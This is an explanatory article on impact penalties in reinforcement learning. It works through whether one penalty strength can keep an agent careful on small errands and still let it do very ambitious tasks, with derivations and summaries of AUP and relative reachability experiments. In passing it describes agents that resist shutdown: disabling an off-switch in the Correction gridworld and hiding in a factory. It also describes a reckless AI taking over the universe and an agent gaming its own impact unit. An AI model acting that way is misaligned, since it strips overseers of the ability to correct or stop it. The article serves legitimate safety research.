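# Can one impact-penalty setting serve both small and very ambitious tasks?

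## What is an impact penalty, and what does its strength setting do?

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward, based on how much the agent changes the world. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a designer writes a reward function (a rule that scores situations or actions with a number) and the agent learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward. The designer multiplies the measured change by a number called the penalty strength, written λ (lambda), before subtracting it. This number determines how much task performance the agent will give up to change the world less.

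A standard example is a household robot that has to fetch a book from across a room. Its designer rewards it for returning with the book, plus a little extra for being quick. A vase stands on the shortest path. The reward function has no term for vases, so walking through the vase scores slightly higher than walking around it, and the robot, working as designed, breaks the vase. The designer could add a term for the vase, but would also have to anticipate everything else the robot might disturb, such as a cat, a laptop cable or a door that should stay shut. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes the same problem in a factory, where a robot with a badly written reward wrecks expensive equipment, and the designers can't undo the damage by correcting the reward afterwards.

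On the podcast AXRP, DeepMind research scientist Victoria Krakovna defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which impacts are necessary. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two tasks. A robot can cross a room without breaking a vase if it takes a little longer, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but also rule out the omelette. A penalty is more flexible, because one of the right size outweighs the robot's small gain from walking through the vase but not its large gain from breaking the eggs. The broken eggs then count as part of the task's intended effect, which includes the change the task is meant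 to bring about and any changes that are unavoidable in doing so.

### The general form

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a formula that covers most of the proposals in the literature. Slightly simplified, it reads:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward as the designer wrote it, including its gaps. The baseline $b_t$ is the state against which the designer measures the agent's impact. The deviation measure $d$ converts the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a single number. The strength λ is zero or greater, and a higher λ makes the agent more cautious.

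Amodei, Olah and colleagues discussed penalising impact in a survey of concrete safety problems (2016). In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) developed a version for a very powerful AI, using μ in place of λ. They hoped that a low-impact requirement would make even a carelessly chosen goal safe, so that an AI with the goal of making paperclips would make a few more and otherwise disturb nothing.

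Researchers mostly choose among three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. It penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and so gives it an incentive to prevent them. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' toy environments, for example, the agent can push a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer eats it. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted or, in Armstrong and Levinstein's version, if nobody had ever managed to switch it on. This removes that incentive, but it can reward the agent for undoing its own good work afterwards, which researchers call offsetting. The stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that moment, so the effects of its earlier actions become part of the baseline.

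Both inaction baselines rest on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving a car on a highway, doing nothing would probably cause a crash.

The deviation measure is harder to choose, because any action rearranges an enormous number of atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world by millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalising the agent when its existence shifts their probabilities. A simpler measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. Its flaw is that the penalty reaches its maximum after one irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised no more than breaking one.

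Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this. For every possible state of the world, the measure compares how easily the agent could reach it from the current state with how easily it could have reached it from the baseline. It records any loss of reachability and counts any gain as zero, and the penalty is the average over all states. Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, and breaking a second vase makes more states unreachable, so the penalty keeps rising with the damage. If someone could mend the vase, the version of the measure that accounts for how long each state takes to reach gives a smaller penalty, because the intact-vase states would take longer to reach but would still be reachable.

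Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, $R_1$ to $R_N$, which stand for other things somebody might want the agent to do. None of them has to be the correct goal. The penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

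where ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The value $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward, with later reward discounted, that the agent could still collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals and the robot knocks over a tin of paint. Its attainable value on keeping the floor clean falls from 8 to 3, its value on stacking boxes stays at 5, and its value on colouring things red rises from 2 to 3. The penalty is 5 + 0 + 1, or 6. Turner and colleagues then divide this sum by a normalising term before λ multiplies it.

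The robot's gain on the red goal adds to its penalty just as a loss would. Nobody minds an agent becoming more able to do useful things, but Turner and colleagues defend penalizing gains with an example about shutdown. If the designers would switch off an agent that did nothing, then an agent that hides in the factory ends up more able to pursue its auxiliary goals than it would have been after shutdown. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize the hiding. Relative reachability in its standard form counts only losses, so the two measures can give different penalties for the same act, and they differ most over acts that make the agent more capable.

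### Readings of λ

The most direct way to read λ is as the amount of reward the agent loses for each unit of measured impact. If λ is 2, it loses two units of reward per unit of impact, and it takes an action only when the extra reward over the alternatives exceeds the extra penalty. If the task's reward has no upper bound, a big enough gain can outweigh the penalty for any amount of disruption. To prevent this, Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the reward to have an upper bound that the agent could come close to without much difficulty, and the penalty to have no bound.

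Turner and colleagues suggest, "loosely speaking", that λ expresses the designer's belief about how wrong the reward might be. A designer with complete confidence in the reward function would set λ to zero, because the function would already include everything that mattered. Lindner and colleagues give a related Bayesian reading, in which the penalty encodes what the designer assumed before seeing the task and λ controls how far the agent may move from that assumption.

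They also describe λ as a Lagrange multiplier, a quantity used in constrained optimisation. Instead of penalising impact, the designer could fix a limit on it and have the agent earn as much reward as it can within that limit. Under suitable conditions, some value of λ gives the penalised problem the same solution as the limited one. That value is the extra reward the agent could earn if the designer relaxed the limit by one unit, so a tight limit usually goes with a high λ. A designer can then think about the limit, which is easier to picture, and use λ to communicate it.

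λ also generally has to convert between units, because reward comes in whatever points the designer chose and impact comes in the units of the deviation measure. Lindner and colleagues note that relative reachability and AUP already measure something like utility, which helps, but the designer still chooses the scale of the task reward. If one designer gives the robot 100 points for the book and another gives it 1 point, the first needs a λ a hundred times higher for the two robots to behave alike.

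These readings are compatible, but they don't all suggest using the same λ for every task. If λ measures how bad it is to disturb the world, a single value seems reasonable, because a broken vase is as bad on one task as on another. If λ represents doubt about the reward, it should vary, because a designer may be nearly certain about the reward for "bring me the book" and quite unsure about the reward for "improve public health". If λ is a Lagrange multiplier, it can vary even when the limit on impact is fixed, because it depends on how much reward a little more impact would add on each task. And if λ is partly a unit conversion, it can stay the same only if the designers have scored all their tasks on a common scale.

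### Too high and too low

These invented numbers for the fetching robot illustrate what goes wrong when the penalty is too weak or too strong. Going round the vase earns 9 points and counts as 1 unit of impact, because the book has moved. Going through the vase earns 10 points and counts as 4 units. Standing still earns no points and has no impact.

| Penalty strength | Stand still | Go round the vase | Go through the vase | What the robot does |
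|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 0 | 8.9 | 9.6 | breaks the vase |
| λ = 2 | 0 | 7 | 2 | fetches the book carefully |
| λ = 20 | 0 | −11 | −70 | nothing |

When λ is too low, the robot behaves almost as if it had no penalty. Setting λ too high makes the penalty for even the job's unavoidable effects larger than the reward for doing the job, so the best-scoring plan is to stand still. Overman and Bayati (2026) describe a similar dilemma between unsafe actions and a paralysed agent in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They describe AUP much as Turner and colleagues published it, with a λ that stays fixed for a given implementation.

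Setting λ too low is worse than setting it too high. If λ is too high, the robot stands still, which is a nuisance, but its owner notices at once and nothing is broken. If λ is too low, the robot may work well for weeks and then break a vase that is in its way. A designer therefore has a reason to set λ on the high side. This does little harm on an errand, where the unavoidable impact is small and even a fairly high λ still lets the robot act. Armstrong and Levinstein were already worried about tasks with more unavoidable impact, and the second challenge they named for their approach was keeping the AI's impact from being too low to do useful work.

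Changing λ cannot fix some failures. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system running a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste, and another produces a larger amount of harmless waste. The penalty favours the toxic reaction because it produces less waste by mass. With a high λ the plant shuts down, and with a lower one it may release toxic waste. The problem is that the deviation measure treats all waste alike, so it makes sense to rule out this kind of fault before blaming the strength setting for a bad result.

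### Ambition is not difficulty

An impact penalty hinders tasks with large effects, whether they are easy or hard. Here, a task's ambition means the size of its intended effect, not the skill it takes.

The clearest case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), he proposed the task of making two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level, though not the molecular level, and putting them on a plate "without destroying the whole damned universe". He picked it because no existing technology can do it, so the AI would have to invent sophisticated biotechnology, though the task is clearly physically possible. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, include the clause "and do nothing else" in their statement of the problem, and they consider that clause the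 part that low-impact research addresses.

The task is extraordinarily hard, but its only intended result is two strawberries on a plate, and if all goes well, someone in the next town would never know. Yudkowsky worried about everything an AI might do to make success more certain, such as building more superintelligences, preventing anyone from shutting it down, or putting up giant fortresses around the strawberries. The task needs none of these enormous side effects. In principle, an impact penalty should handle this case easily, because the careful plan has far less impact than the reckless one.

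An agent told to "do nothing else" will still have side effects. The atoms in the strawberries have to come from somewhere, the laboratory uses electricity, and the new biotechnology will still exist afterwards unless someone disposes of it. How much these effects matter depends on the deviation measure. Inventing a biotechnology lets an agent achieve many goals it could not achieve before. AUP penalises that increase, while the loss-only form of relative reachability does not. A task's intended effect can therefore look small to people but be fairly large by the measure in use.

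Ending a disease may be no harder than the strawberry task, and could well be easier, but it would save millions of people. They would go on to work, vote, have children and move house, and hospitals would close wards or fill them with other patients. On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested to Krakovna that it would be very hard to write all the good consequences of a cancer cure into the reward. Krakovna agreed that they are difficult to specify and can be hard to separate from side effects. Arbital's *Low impact* also uses curing cancer with minimum impact to show the approach's difficulties. Success at such a task should register as a very large change on any of the deviation measures above that is sensitive to magnitude, even if the agent worked flawlessly and harmed nobody.

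Armstrong and Levinstein use both "cure this person's cancer" and "cure cancer" as examples of goals. The medical problem may be similarly hard in the two cases, but the first goal affects a single patient, while the second changes the age structure of whole countries. A task can also have a large impact without being intellectually hard, such as painting all cars pink, an example from the Alignment Forum's entry on *low impact*.

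A designer who has found a λ that makes the robot go around the vase would naturally want to reuse it for other tasks. An impact penalty was attractive because it was meant to cover all the considerations the designer forgot, on any task, and having to choose a new strength for each task loses some of that advantage. The question is whether a single value of λ can be strict enough to protect the vase during an errand and lenient enough to let an agent end a disease, but not so lenient that the agent does so recklessly.

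## Why might a setting that suits an errand fail on a large task?

In the vase example, the robot would have fetched the book carefully at any λ between 1/3 and 9. This is the errand's working range, meaning the values of λ at which doing the task carefully beats both doing nothing and doing it carelessly. A single setting can serve both an errand and a large task only if it lies inside both working ranges.

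### The limits of the working range

Suppose an agent has three plans. It can do nothing, which earns no value and has no impact. It can do the task carefully, which earns value $u$ and changes the world by $N$, the size of the intended effect. Or it can do the task carelessly, which earns slightly more, $u + g$, but adds a side effect of size $S$. With a penalty of strength λ, the careful plan scores $u - \lambda N$ and the careless plan scores $u + g - \lambda(N + S)$.

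The careful plan beats doing nothing if its score is above zero, so λ has to be below $u/N$. It beats the careless plan if the extra penalty, $\lambda S$, is bigger than the extra gain, $g$, so λ has to be above $g/S$. The working range is therefore

$$\frac{g}{S} < \lambda < \frac{u}{N}$$

The intended effect $N$ changes only the upper limit, not the lower one, because the careful and careless plans both produce $N$ and incur the same penalty for it. If a task becomes more ambitious and nothing else about it changes, the upper limit falls until it is below the lower one.

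A range exists only if $g/S$ is smaller than $u/N$, which is the same as requiring

$$\frac{S}{N} > \frac{g}{u}$$

A penalty can deter a careless shortcut without stopping the task only if the shortcut's side effect, as a share of the intended effect, exceeds its gain, as a share of the task's value. For example, a shortcut that improves the result by 5% must add more than 5% to the total impact. Naiff and Goel warn that adjusting λ until the agent behaves well assumes that there is a "safe and effective" middle to find. With three plans, that assumption holds exactly when this inequality does.

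The derivation assumes that impacts add up, which may not hold exactly on a measure such as relative reachability. It also gives the agent only one shortcut, when a real task offers many. Each shortcut has its own ratio of gain to damage, and the lower limit on λ is set by the largest of these ratios, which may belong to a fairly minor shortcut.

### An errand and a large task

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The errand is to fetch a book. Fetching it carefully is worth 1 and has an intended effect of 1, while the shortcut through the vase gains an extra 0.05 and adds a side effect of 2. The large task is to end a disease. The designer again scores success at 1, but the intended effect is 1,000. Skipping some of the checks on a new drug would gain the agent an extra 0.05 and add a side effect of 200.

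The working range for λ is 0.05/2 = 0.025 to 1/1 = 1 for the errand and 0.05/200 = 0.00025 to 1/1,000 = 0.001 for the large task. Even the highest λ that allows the large task is 25 times too low to protect the vase during the errand. The table gives the scores at three settings. Doing nothing always scores 0.

| Penalty strength | Errand, careful | Errand, careless | Large task, careful | Large task, careless |
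|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | −99 | −118.95 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.02 | −9 | −10.95 |
| λ = 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 1.0485 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

At λ = 0.1, the agent fetches the book carefully but does nothing about the disease. At λ = 0.0005, it ends the disease carefully but breaks the vase on the errand. It would accept up to 100 units of side effects, the equivalent of fifty broken vases, to gain 0.05 on the errand. An intermediate value, λ = 0.01, fails on both tasks because it is too low to save the vase and too high to let the agent treat anybody.

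In a more dramatic example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people ask a low-impact AI to aim the laser that would deflect it. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that the low-impact requirement would prevent a single AI from doing this. In their baseline the AI never runs, so if nobody else stops the asteroid, it hits the Earth. Saving the Earth would therefore be an enormous deviation from the baseline, even though it would leave the world much as people want it.

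The errand also limits how ambitious other tasks can be. Protecting the vase requires a λ above 0.025, so if every task is worth 1, the agent will only do tasks with an intended effect below 40. Preventing smaller harms can lower this limit. Suppose another shortcut gains the same 0.05 by scratching a table, which counts as 0.2 units of impact. Preventing the scratch requires a λ above 0.25, so the agent will only do tasks with an intended effect below 4.

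Researchers have also seen the effect of a penalty vary by task in constrained reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field in which the designer penalises particular costs instead of impact in general. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) compared several penalty strengths on five simulated control tasks. Strengths of 0.1 or less often gave higher rewards with more violations, while strengths of 1, 10 and 100 usually gave fewer violations with lower rewards. It concluded that there is "no universally good penalty coefficient value for all tasks". This supports the general point about fixed penalties but doesn't isolate the effect of ambition, because the tasks weren't chosen to differ in the size of their intended effects.

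### Tasks with no working range

So far, some values of λ have worked for the large task, though those values don't suit the errand. Now suppose that skipping the checks adds a side effect of 20 instead of 200. The lower limit rises to 0.05/20, or 0.0025, while the upper limit is still 0.001. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the careful plan never has the best score. If the designer gradually lowers λ from a high value, the agent does nothing until λ reaches about 0.00103 and then switches directly to the careless plan.

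A smaller side effect is harder to prevent because the agent gains just as much from the shortcut, while the penalty for taking it is a tenth of what it was. A side effect of 20 is still as bad as breaking ten vases, but it adds only 2% to the impact of a task whose intended effect is 1,000, and the shortcut improves the result by 5%. On this task, no setting can deter a shortcut with that gain unless the shortcut's side effect is larger than 50.

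Much larger side effects are easier to deter. If the shortcut added 5,000 units of impact, any λ above 0.00001 would make the careful plan better than the careless one. So a penalty weak enough to permit a large task may still prevent disasters bigger than the task itself, while allowing harms that are small compared with its intended effect. A designer mainly worried about an AI taking over the world might accept this, as long as the task has some plan that isn't itself a catastrophe, but it would not satisfy a designer who wanted the agent to be as careful with people's belongings on a large project as on an errand.

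The intended effect can also be larger than the task description suggests. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the fact that an AI had done something might be reported and discussed, and might influence AI development, economic policy and philosophy. They say some tasks may have no safe range for the penalty strength, because the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact. In the formula, any publicity that follows from both the careful and careless plans adds to $N$ but not to $S$, so it lowers the upper limit without changing the lower limit.

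Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem in chaotic environments, where even an ordinary movement can eventually change the weather. If the deviation measure counts all these changes, every action appears to have a large impact, and the agent does nothing unless λ is small. But a small λ may fail to prevent real side effects. They add that the problem gets worse as agents become better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions. A λ that worked for one agent could therefore stop a more capable successor from doing the same task, because the successor foresees more consequences.

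Some experiments suggest that the range of workable penalty strengths can be narrow or missing. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot on the Ant-Circle task with penalties of fixed strength. At a strength of 1, the robot collected a lot of reward but incurred very large penalties. At a strength of 5, it kept penalties low but never learned to earn any reward. Any workable range for that task therefore lies within a factor of five. On another task, removing patterns from a grid, Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* found "no intermediate sweet spot" between performance and safety. However, the derivation above assumes that the agent finds the best plan for any given λ, and these agents may have failed partly because careful behaviour was hard to learn.

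### Comparing plans by what each one adds

The formula can be extended to any number of plans with a result from TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* TurnTrout is the online name of Alex Turner, the lead author of *Conservative Agency*. The post divides impact by a number R, which is 1/λ. In terms of λ, its "scaled domination criterion" concerns two plans, one of which has more value and at least as much impact as the other. If it has strictly more impact, the agent prefers it when

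$$\lambda < \frac{\text{extra value}}{\text{extra impact}}$$

The careful plan adds a value of $u$ and an impact of $N$ compared with doing nothing, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing when λ is below $u/N$. The careless plan adds a further $g$ in value and $S$ in impact, so the agent prefers it to the careful plan when λ is below $g/S$. The working range therefore lies between $g/S$ and $u/N$.

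TurnTrout explains the criterion with an example about earning money, in which dollars stand for value and hours stand for impact. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, a newspaper round pays $45 for four hours, and tending a garden pays $15 for one hour. The garden is never worth choosing when the lawn is available. λ is the dollar value of an hour of your time.

The newspaper round pays $11.25 an hour on average, but it is the best choice only if your time is worth less than about $8.33 an hour. That is because it pays an extra $25 for an extra three hours compared with mowing the lawn. If your time is worth between $8.33 and $20 an hour, mowing the lawn is better, and above $20 it is better to stay at home. For example, if your time is worth exactly $11.25 an hour, mowing the lawn leaves you $8.75 better off, while the newspaper round leaves you no better off.

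Large tasks often include a smaller option equivalent to the lawn. Suppose the agent could eliminate the disease only in the region where it is most common, for a value of 0.6 and an impact of 300. Ending it everywhere would add 0.4 in value and 700 in impact. The agent then chooses the full cure only if λ is below 0.4/700, or about 0.00057, whereas 0.001 was low enough without the regional option. For any λ between 0.00057 and 0.002, it cures the one region and stops. TurnTrout proves a general version of this under the heading "Deals get worse over time". Once an agent has taken the plan with the best ratio of value to impact, switching to a more ambitious plan adds less value per unit of added impact than that plan would have offered over doing nothing.

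The three-plan formula's upper limit on λ, $u/N$, is correct only if the agent must choose between doing all of a large task carefully and doing none of it. If a partial version would achieve most of the value with much less impact, λ has to be lower still for the agent to choose the whole task. But a λ that is too high for the whole task may then produce a useful partial result instead of nothing.

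### Scoring both tasks in a common currency

The mismatch between the errand and the large task came partly from giving both a value of 1, though few people think fetching a book is worth as much as ending a disease. Suppose the designer instead values both tasks in the same units, with ending the disease worth 1,000 times as much as fetching the book. The careless gain is still 5% of the task's value, so for the large task it becomes 50. With a side effect of 200, the large task's working range now runs from 50/200 to 1,000/1,000, or 0.25 to 1. The errand's range is still 0.025 to 1, so any λ between 0.25 and 1 works for both.

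At λ = 0.5, for example, the errand scores 0.5 if done carefully and −0.45 if done carelessly. The large task scores 500 if done carefully and 450 if done carelessly. So the agent does both tasks carefully with the same setting.

The valuation doesn't have to be very precise. If the designer is free to choose λ afterwards, the two ranges overlap for any valuation of the cure between 25 and 4,000 times the value of the errand. If λ is already fixed at 0.5, the valuation has to be between 500 and 2,000. Below 500 the agent won't act, and above 2,000 it will skip the checks. The designer still has to say roughly how much a cure is worth compared with a book, though, and an impact penalty was supposed to reduce the number of such judgements.

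*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) found in experiments with fixed penalties that tasks on which the agent could earn a lot of reward needed a stronger penalty to keep it within its constraints. On tasks with less reward to earn, the same penalty strengths could produce very different behaviour and often poor solutions. The paper also noted that an agent earns more reward as training progresses. A penalty that suits a trained agent may therefore be too large at the start, when the agent might learn only to satisfy the constraint and ignore the task.

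Using a common currency shifts the range of λ that works, but it can't create a range where none exists. Multiplying a task's value by 1,000 multiplies both limits by 1,000, so their ratio stays the same. When the side effect of skipping the checks is only 20, the large task's lower limit becomes 50/20, or 2.5, and its upper limit becomes 1, so no λ produces the careful plan. Helping in that case would require changing how the penalty treats the intended effect, such as removing that effect before multiplying by λ.

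A drawback of the common currency is that the agent will accept more damage when the stakes are higher. At λ = 0.5, it will accept a side effect of up to 0.1 for the gain from being careless on the errand, which is much less than the effect of breaking a vase. On the large task the limit rises to 100, so the agent would break forty-five vases to do the job 5% better.

If the values are right, this is hard to object to, since most people would break forty-five vases to end a disease 5% more effectively. But designers use an impact penalty because they suspect that the values are wrong. If the 5% improvement from skipping the checks is only an error in the reward, the agent has done 90 units of damage for no benefit. The same percentage error on the errand would have led it to accept almost no damage. The agent is therefore least protected against reward errors on large tasks, where they are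 likely to do the most harm.

### Very large values and the bound on utility

In the comments on TurnTrout's post, Donald Hobson gave an extreme example of this worry. He imagined an AI that finds a plan with an impact of $10^{50}$ and a utility of $10^{1000}$. He wrote that such a plan probably involves taking over the universe, and he didn't want the AI to carry it out. But the penalty would outweigh the utility only if its multiplier, λ, were above $10^{950}$, and a penalty that strong would rule out every ordinary task. Hobson thought a fixed limit on impact would be better than a penalty multiplied by a constant.

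TurnTrout replied that utility in the post ranges only from 0 to 1. With that bound, any λ above $10^{-50}$ makes Hobson's plan worse than doing nothing. TurnTrout also cited a theorem in the post that gives conditions for reasonable plans to become optimal well before catastrophic ones do. Armstrong and Levinstein had asked for a bounded reward for the same reason.

This is a good answer for an agent with one task, the case the post considers, but it doesn't help a designer who wants one λ for many tasks. If utility runs from 0 to 1 on every task, perfectly fetching the book and perfectly ending the disease both score 1. The first version of the example had the same setup, apart from a trivial difference in scale, and its two working ranges were a factor of 25 apart. The bound that stops Hobson's plan also removes the information that made one λ suitable for both tasks.

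A setting that suits an errand can fail on a large task if the designer rescales the task's utility but not its impact. A proposition in the post's appendix shows that multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best at each setting. A designer can therefore scale a task's utility to between 0 and 1 without changing the agent's behaviour, as long as the impact shrinks by the same factor. But if the designer divides the value of ending the disease by 1,000 and leaves its impact alone, that has the same effect as multiplying λ by 1,000. A λ of 0.5 then acts on the large task like a λ of 500 in the common currency, and the agent does nothing.

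Hobson's alternative is a fixed limit on impact. When the side effect of skipping the checks is 20, a limit of 1,010 allows the careful plan and rules out the careless one, which no λ can do. But a limit is even harder to share between tasks. The errand needs a limit of at least 1 and below 3, while the large task needs one of at least 1,000. Measuring the value of both tasks in a common unit doesn't help, because a plan's value doesn't affect whether its impact is within the limit. TurnTrout answered that there are good theoretical reasons to avoid such limits. The post's reasons for preferring the multiplied penalty are that it tends to leave more room before catastrophes and accounts for diminishing returns.

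A designer could also keep both the bound and the common currency by scoring every task on a single scale from 0 to roughly 1. Ending the disease would be worth 1 and fetching the book 0.001. Any λ between 0.00025 and 0.001 would then work for both, and Hobson's plan would still score below doing nothing. But ending the disease is now at the top of the scale, so a task with an intended effect of a million could also be worth no more than about 1. The agent would do that task only if λ were below about 0.000001, which is too low to protect the vase on the errand, since that takes a λ above 0.000025.

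## Has one setting worked across several tasks in experiments?

The number that a deviation measure produces depends partly on arbitrary choices by the designer. With AUP, for example, multiplying an auxiliary reward function by ten doesn't change the best way to pursue it, but it makes every change in the agent's attainable value ten times bigger. A designer who rescaled the auxiliary goals would then need a new λ, even for the same robot in the same room. Turner and colleagues normalised the penalty to deal with this, then used one value of λ in five environments.

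### Dividing by the agent's total ability

For an action $a$ in state $s$, AUP's full reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}} = R - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}, \qquad \text{where } \text{Scale} = Q_1(s,\varnothing) + \dots + Q_N(s,\varnothing)$$

The divisor, Scale, is the total value the agent could still attain across its auxiliary goals if it did nothing now. When the robot in the earlier example knocked over the paint, its penalty was 6. If it had done nothing, its attainable values would have been 8, 5 and 2, which total 15, so the normalised penalty is 6/15, or 0.4. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten gives 60/150, which is still 0.4. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the robot loses about 0.27 of a point for the spill.

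Even with the division, the penalty still depends on some arbitrary choices. Adding the same constant to every auxiliary reward raises the total but not the differences, so the same spill counts for less. Turner and colleagues offer an alternative, which is to divide by the penalty for some mild action, and prove that neither adding a constant nor rescaling the rewards then matters.

### Why no agent finishes when λ is above 1

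In four of the five environments, the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal square. The agent can't collect any more reward after that, so its attainable value on every auxiliary goal drops to zero. The penalty for the final step is therefore

$$\sum_i \left|0 - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right| = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing) = \text{Scale}$$

Dividing this by Scale gives exactly 1, so the penalty for finishing is λ. The agent also gets 1 point for reaching the goal, so its total score is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, finishing scores less than standing still, and the agent never finishes.

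This holds for any room layout and any set of auxiliary goals with positive rewards. The upper limit of the working range is at most 1 in every environment of this kind, and small penalties for the steps along the way can lower it slightly. A designer therefore knows before running anything that a λ of 3 is too high.

However, the limit is the same everywhere only because finishing ends the episode. The agent receives a penalty of λ for losing all its future opportunities, whatever the task did to the world. If ending a disease also ended the episode, the penalty for the last step would be λ, just as it is for fetching a book. A real agent would usually still exist after either task, and the penalty would then depend on how much the task had changed its abilities.

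Dividing by total ability can also make the measured side effect very small. Suppose an agent has 30 auxiliary goals of equal value, and breaking a vase reduces its attainable value on one of them by a tenth. The normalised side effect is 1/300. λ would have to be above 15 to prevent a shortcut worth 0.05, but the agent stops finishing its task once λ passes 1. This is less of a problem in a tiny gridworld, where a crate stuck in a corner affects many randomly chosen goals.

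### Rescaling the task reward

Normalisation corrects the units of the impact but not those of the task reward, so λ still has to rise and fall with the points the designer awards. Turner and colleagues prove this for AUP by multiplying the task reward and λ by the same positive number $c$:

$$cR - c\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}} = c\,R_{\text{AUP}}$$

Multiplying the goal's reward and the penalty weight λ by the same number leaves the agent's best behaviour unchanged. If the goal were worth 50 points instead of 1, the limit on λ would rise from 1 to 50, and a λ of 0.67 would become 33.5. A published value of λ therefore means little unless the reward is also known. Turner and colleagues could use one λ across environments partly because they set the reward to 1 in all of them.

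### The impact unit

The first version of AUP, from 2018, instead divided the penalty by an impact unit, which is the penalty for sending a signal to a device the designer builds. Each time the device receives the signal, it makes one paperclip, using a tiny amount of energy. The agent re-estimates the impact unit at every step, and the designer gives the agent a budget of a certain number of units.

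The agent scores a plan by its task utility, which runs from 0 to 1, minus the plan's penalty divided by the whole budget. A plan that goes over budget therefore always scores below doing nothing. A budget of $B$ units is equivalent to a λ of $1/B$ when impact is measured in those units.

In one worked example, the unit is 0.5 and the budget is one unit. Knocking over a bucket of paint achieves the agent's goal, so it has a utility of 1, and its raw penalty is 0.25. It scores 1 − 0.25/0.5, or 0.5, so the agent does it. Walking into a closet through a one-way door achieves nothing and has a raw penalty of 0.5, so it scores 0 − 0.5/0.5, or −1.

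An agent could cheat by making the reference action more disruptive, since everything else would then look mild in comparison. To prevent this, the 2018 design gives a penalty of 1.01 to any action the agent expects to raise the unit, which is the reference action's penalty. No plan can earn enough to offset 1.01. The designer can also set the unit to the smallest non-zero penalty among 50 similar actions, in case making one paperclip has more impact than expected.

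Measured in impact units, fetching a book might need a budget of a few paperclips, while ending a disease might need millions, so the designer would have to choose which task the budget suits. The 2018 plan was to start with a small budget and raise it slowly until the agent became useful. Dividing by the agent's total ability avoids picking a reference action, but it gives impact only as a share of what the agent could otherwise do.

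### Five gridworlds with one λ

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in small gridworlds, where the agent can move in four directions or do nothing for up to 20 steps. The environments contain different hazards:

- In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner, where it will be stuck.
- In Damage, a person paces back and forth, and the agent can bump into them.
- In Correction, the agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch.
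- In Offset, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and it should not put the vase back afterwards.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not block it.

The agent earned 1 point for completing the task. The experimenters deducted 2 points for the side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction. In each trial, they generated 30 auxiliary reward functions, each giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. The learning agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly followed its best current plan for another 2,000. The experimenters averaged its performance over 50 trials.

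Turner and colleagues compared this agent with several that planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the environment. All the AUP agents used a λ of 0.67. The relative reachability agent used 0.2, which they chose to match earlier results. A tick in the table means the agent achieved the best available outcome.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
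| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, planning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, learning without a model | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| AUP, inaction baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| AUP, counting only losses | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |

The planning version of AUP passed all five tests with one setting, so one λ can transfer between environments. The tests were a little less demanding than this suggests, because only Options, Damage and Correction require λ to be high enough to prevent bad behaviour. Offset and Interference test whether the penalty itself causes bad behaviour, and the agent with no penalty also passed them.

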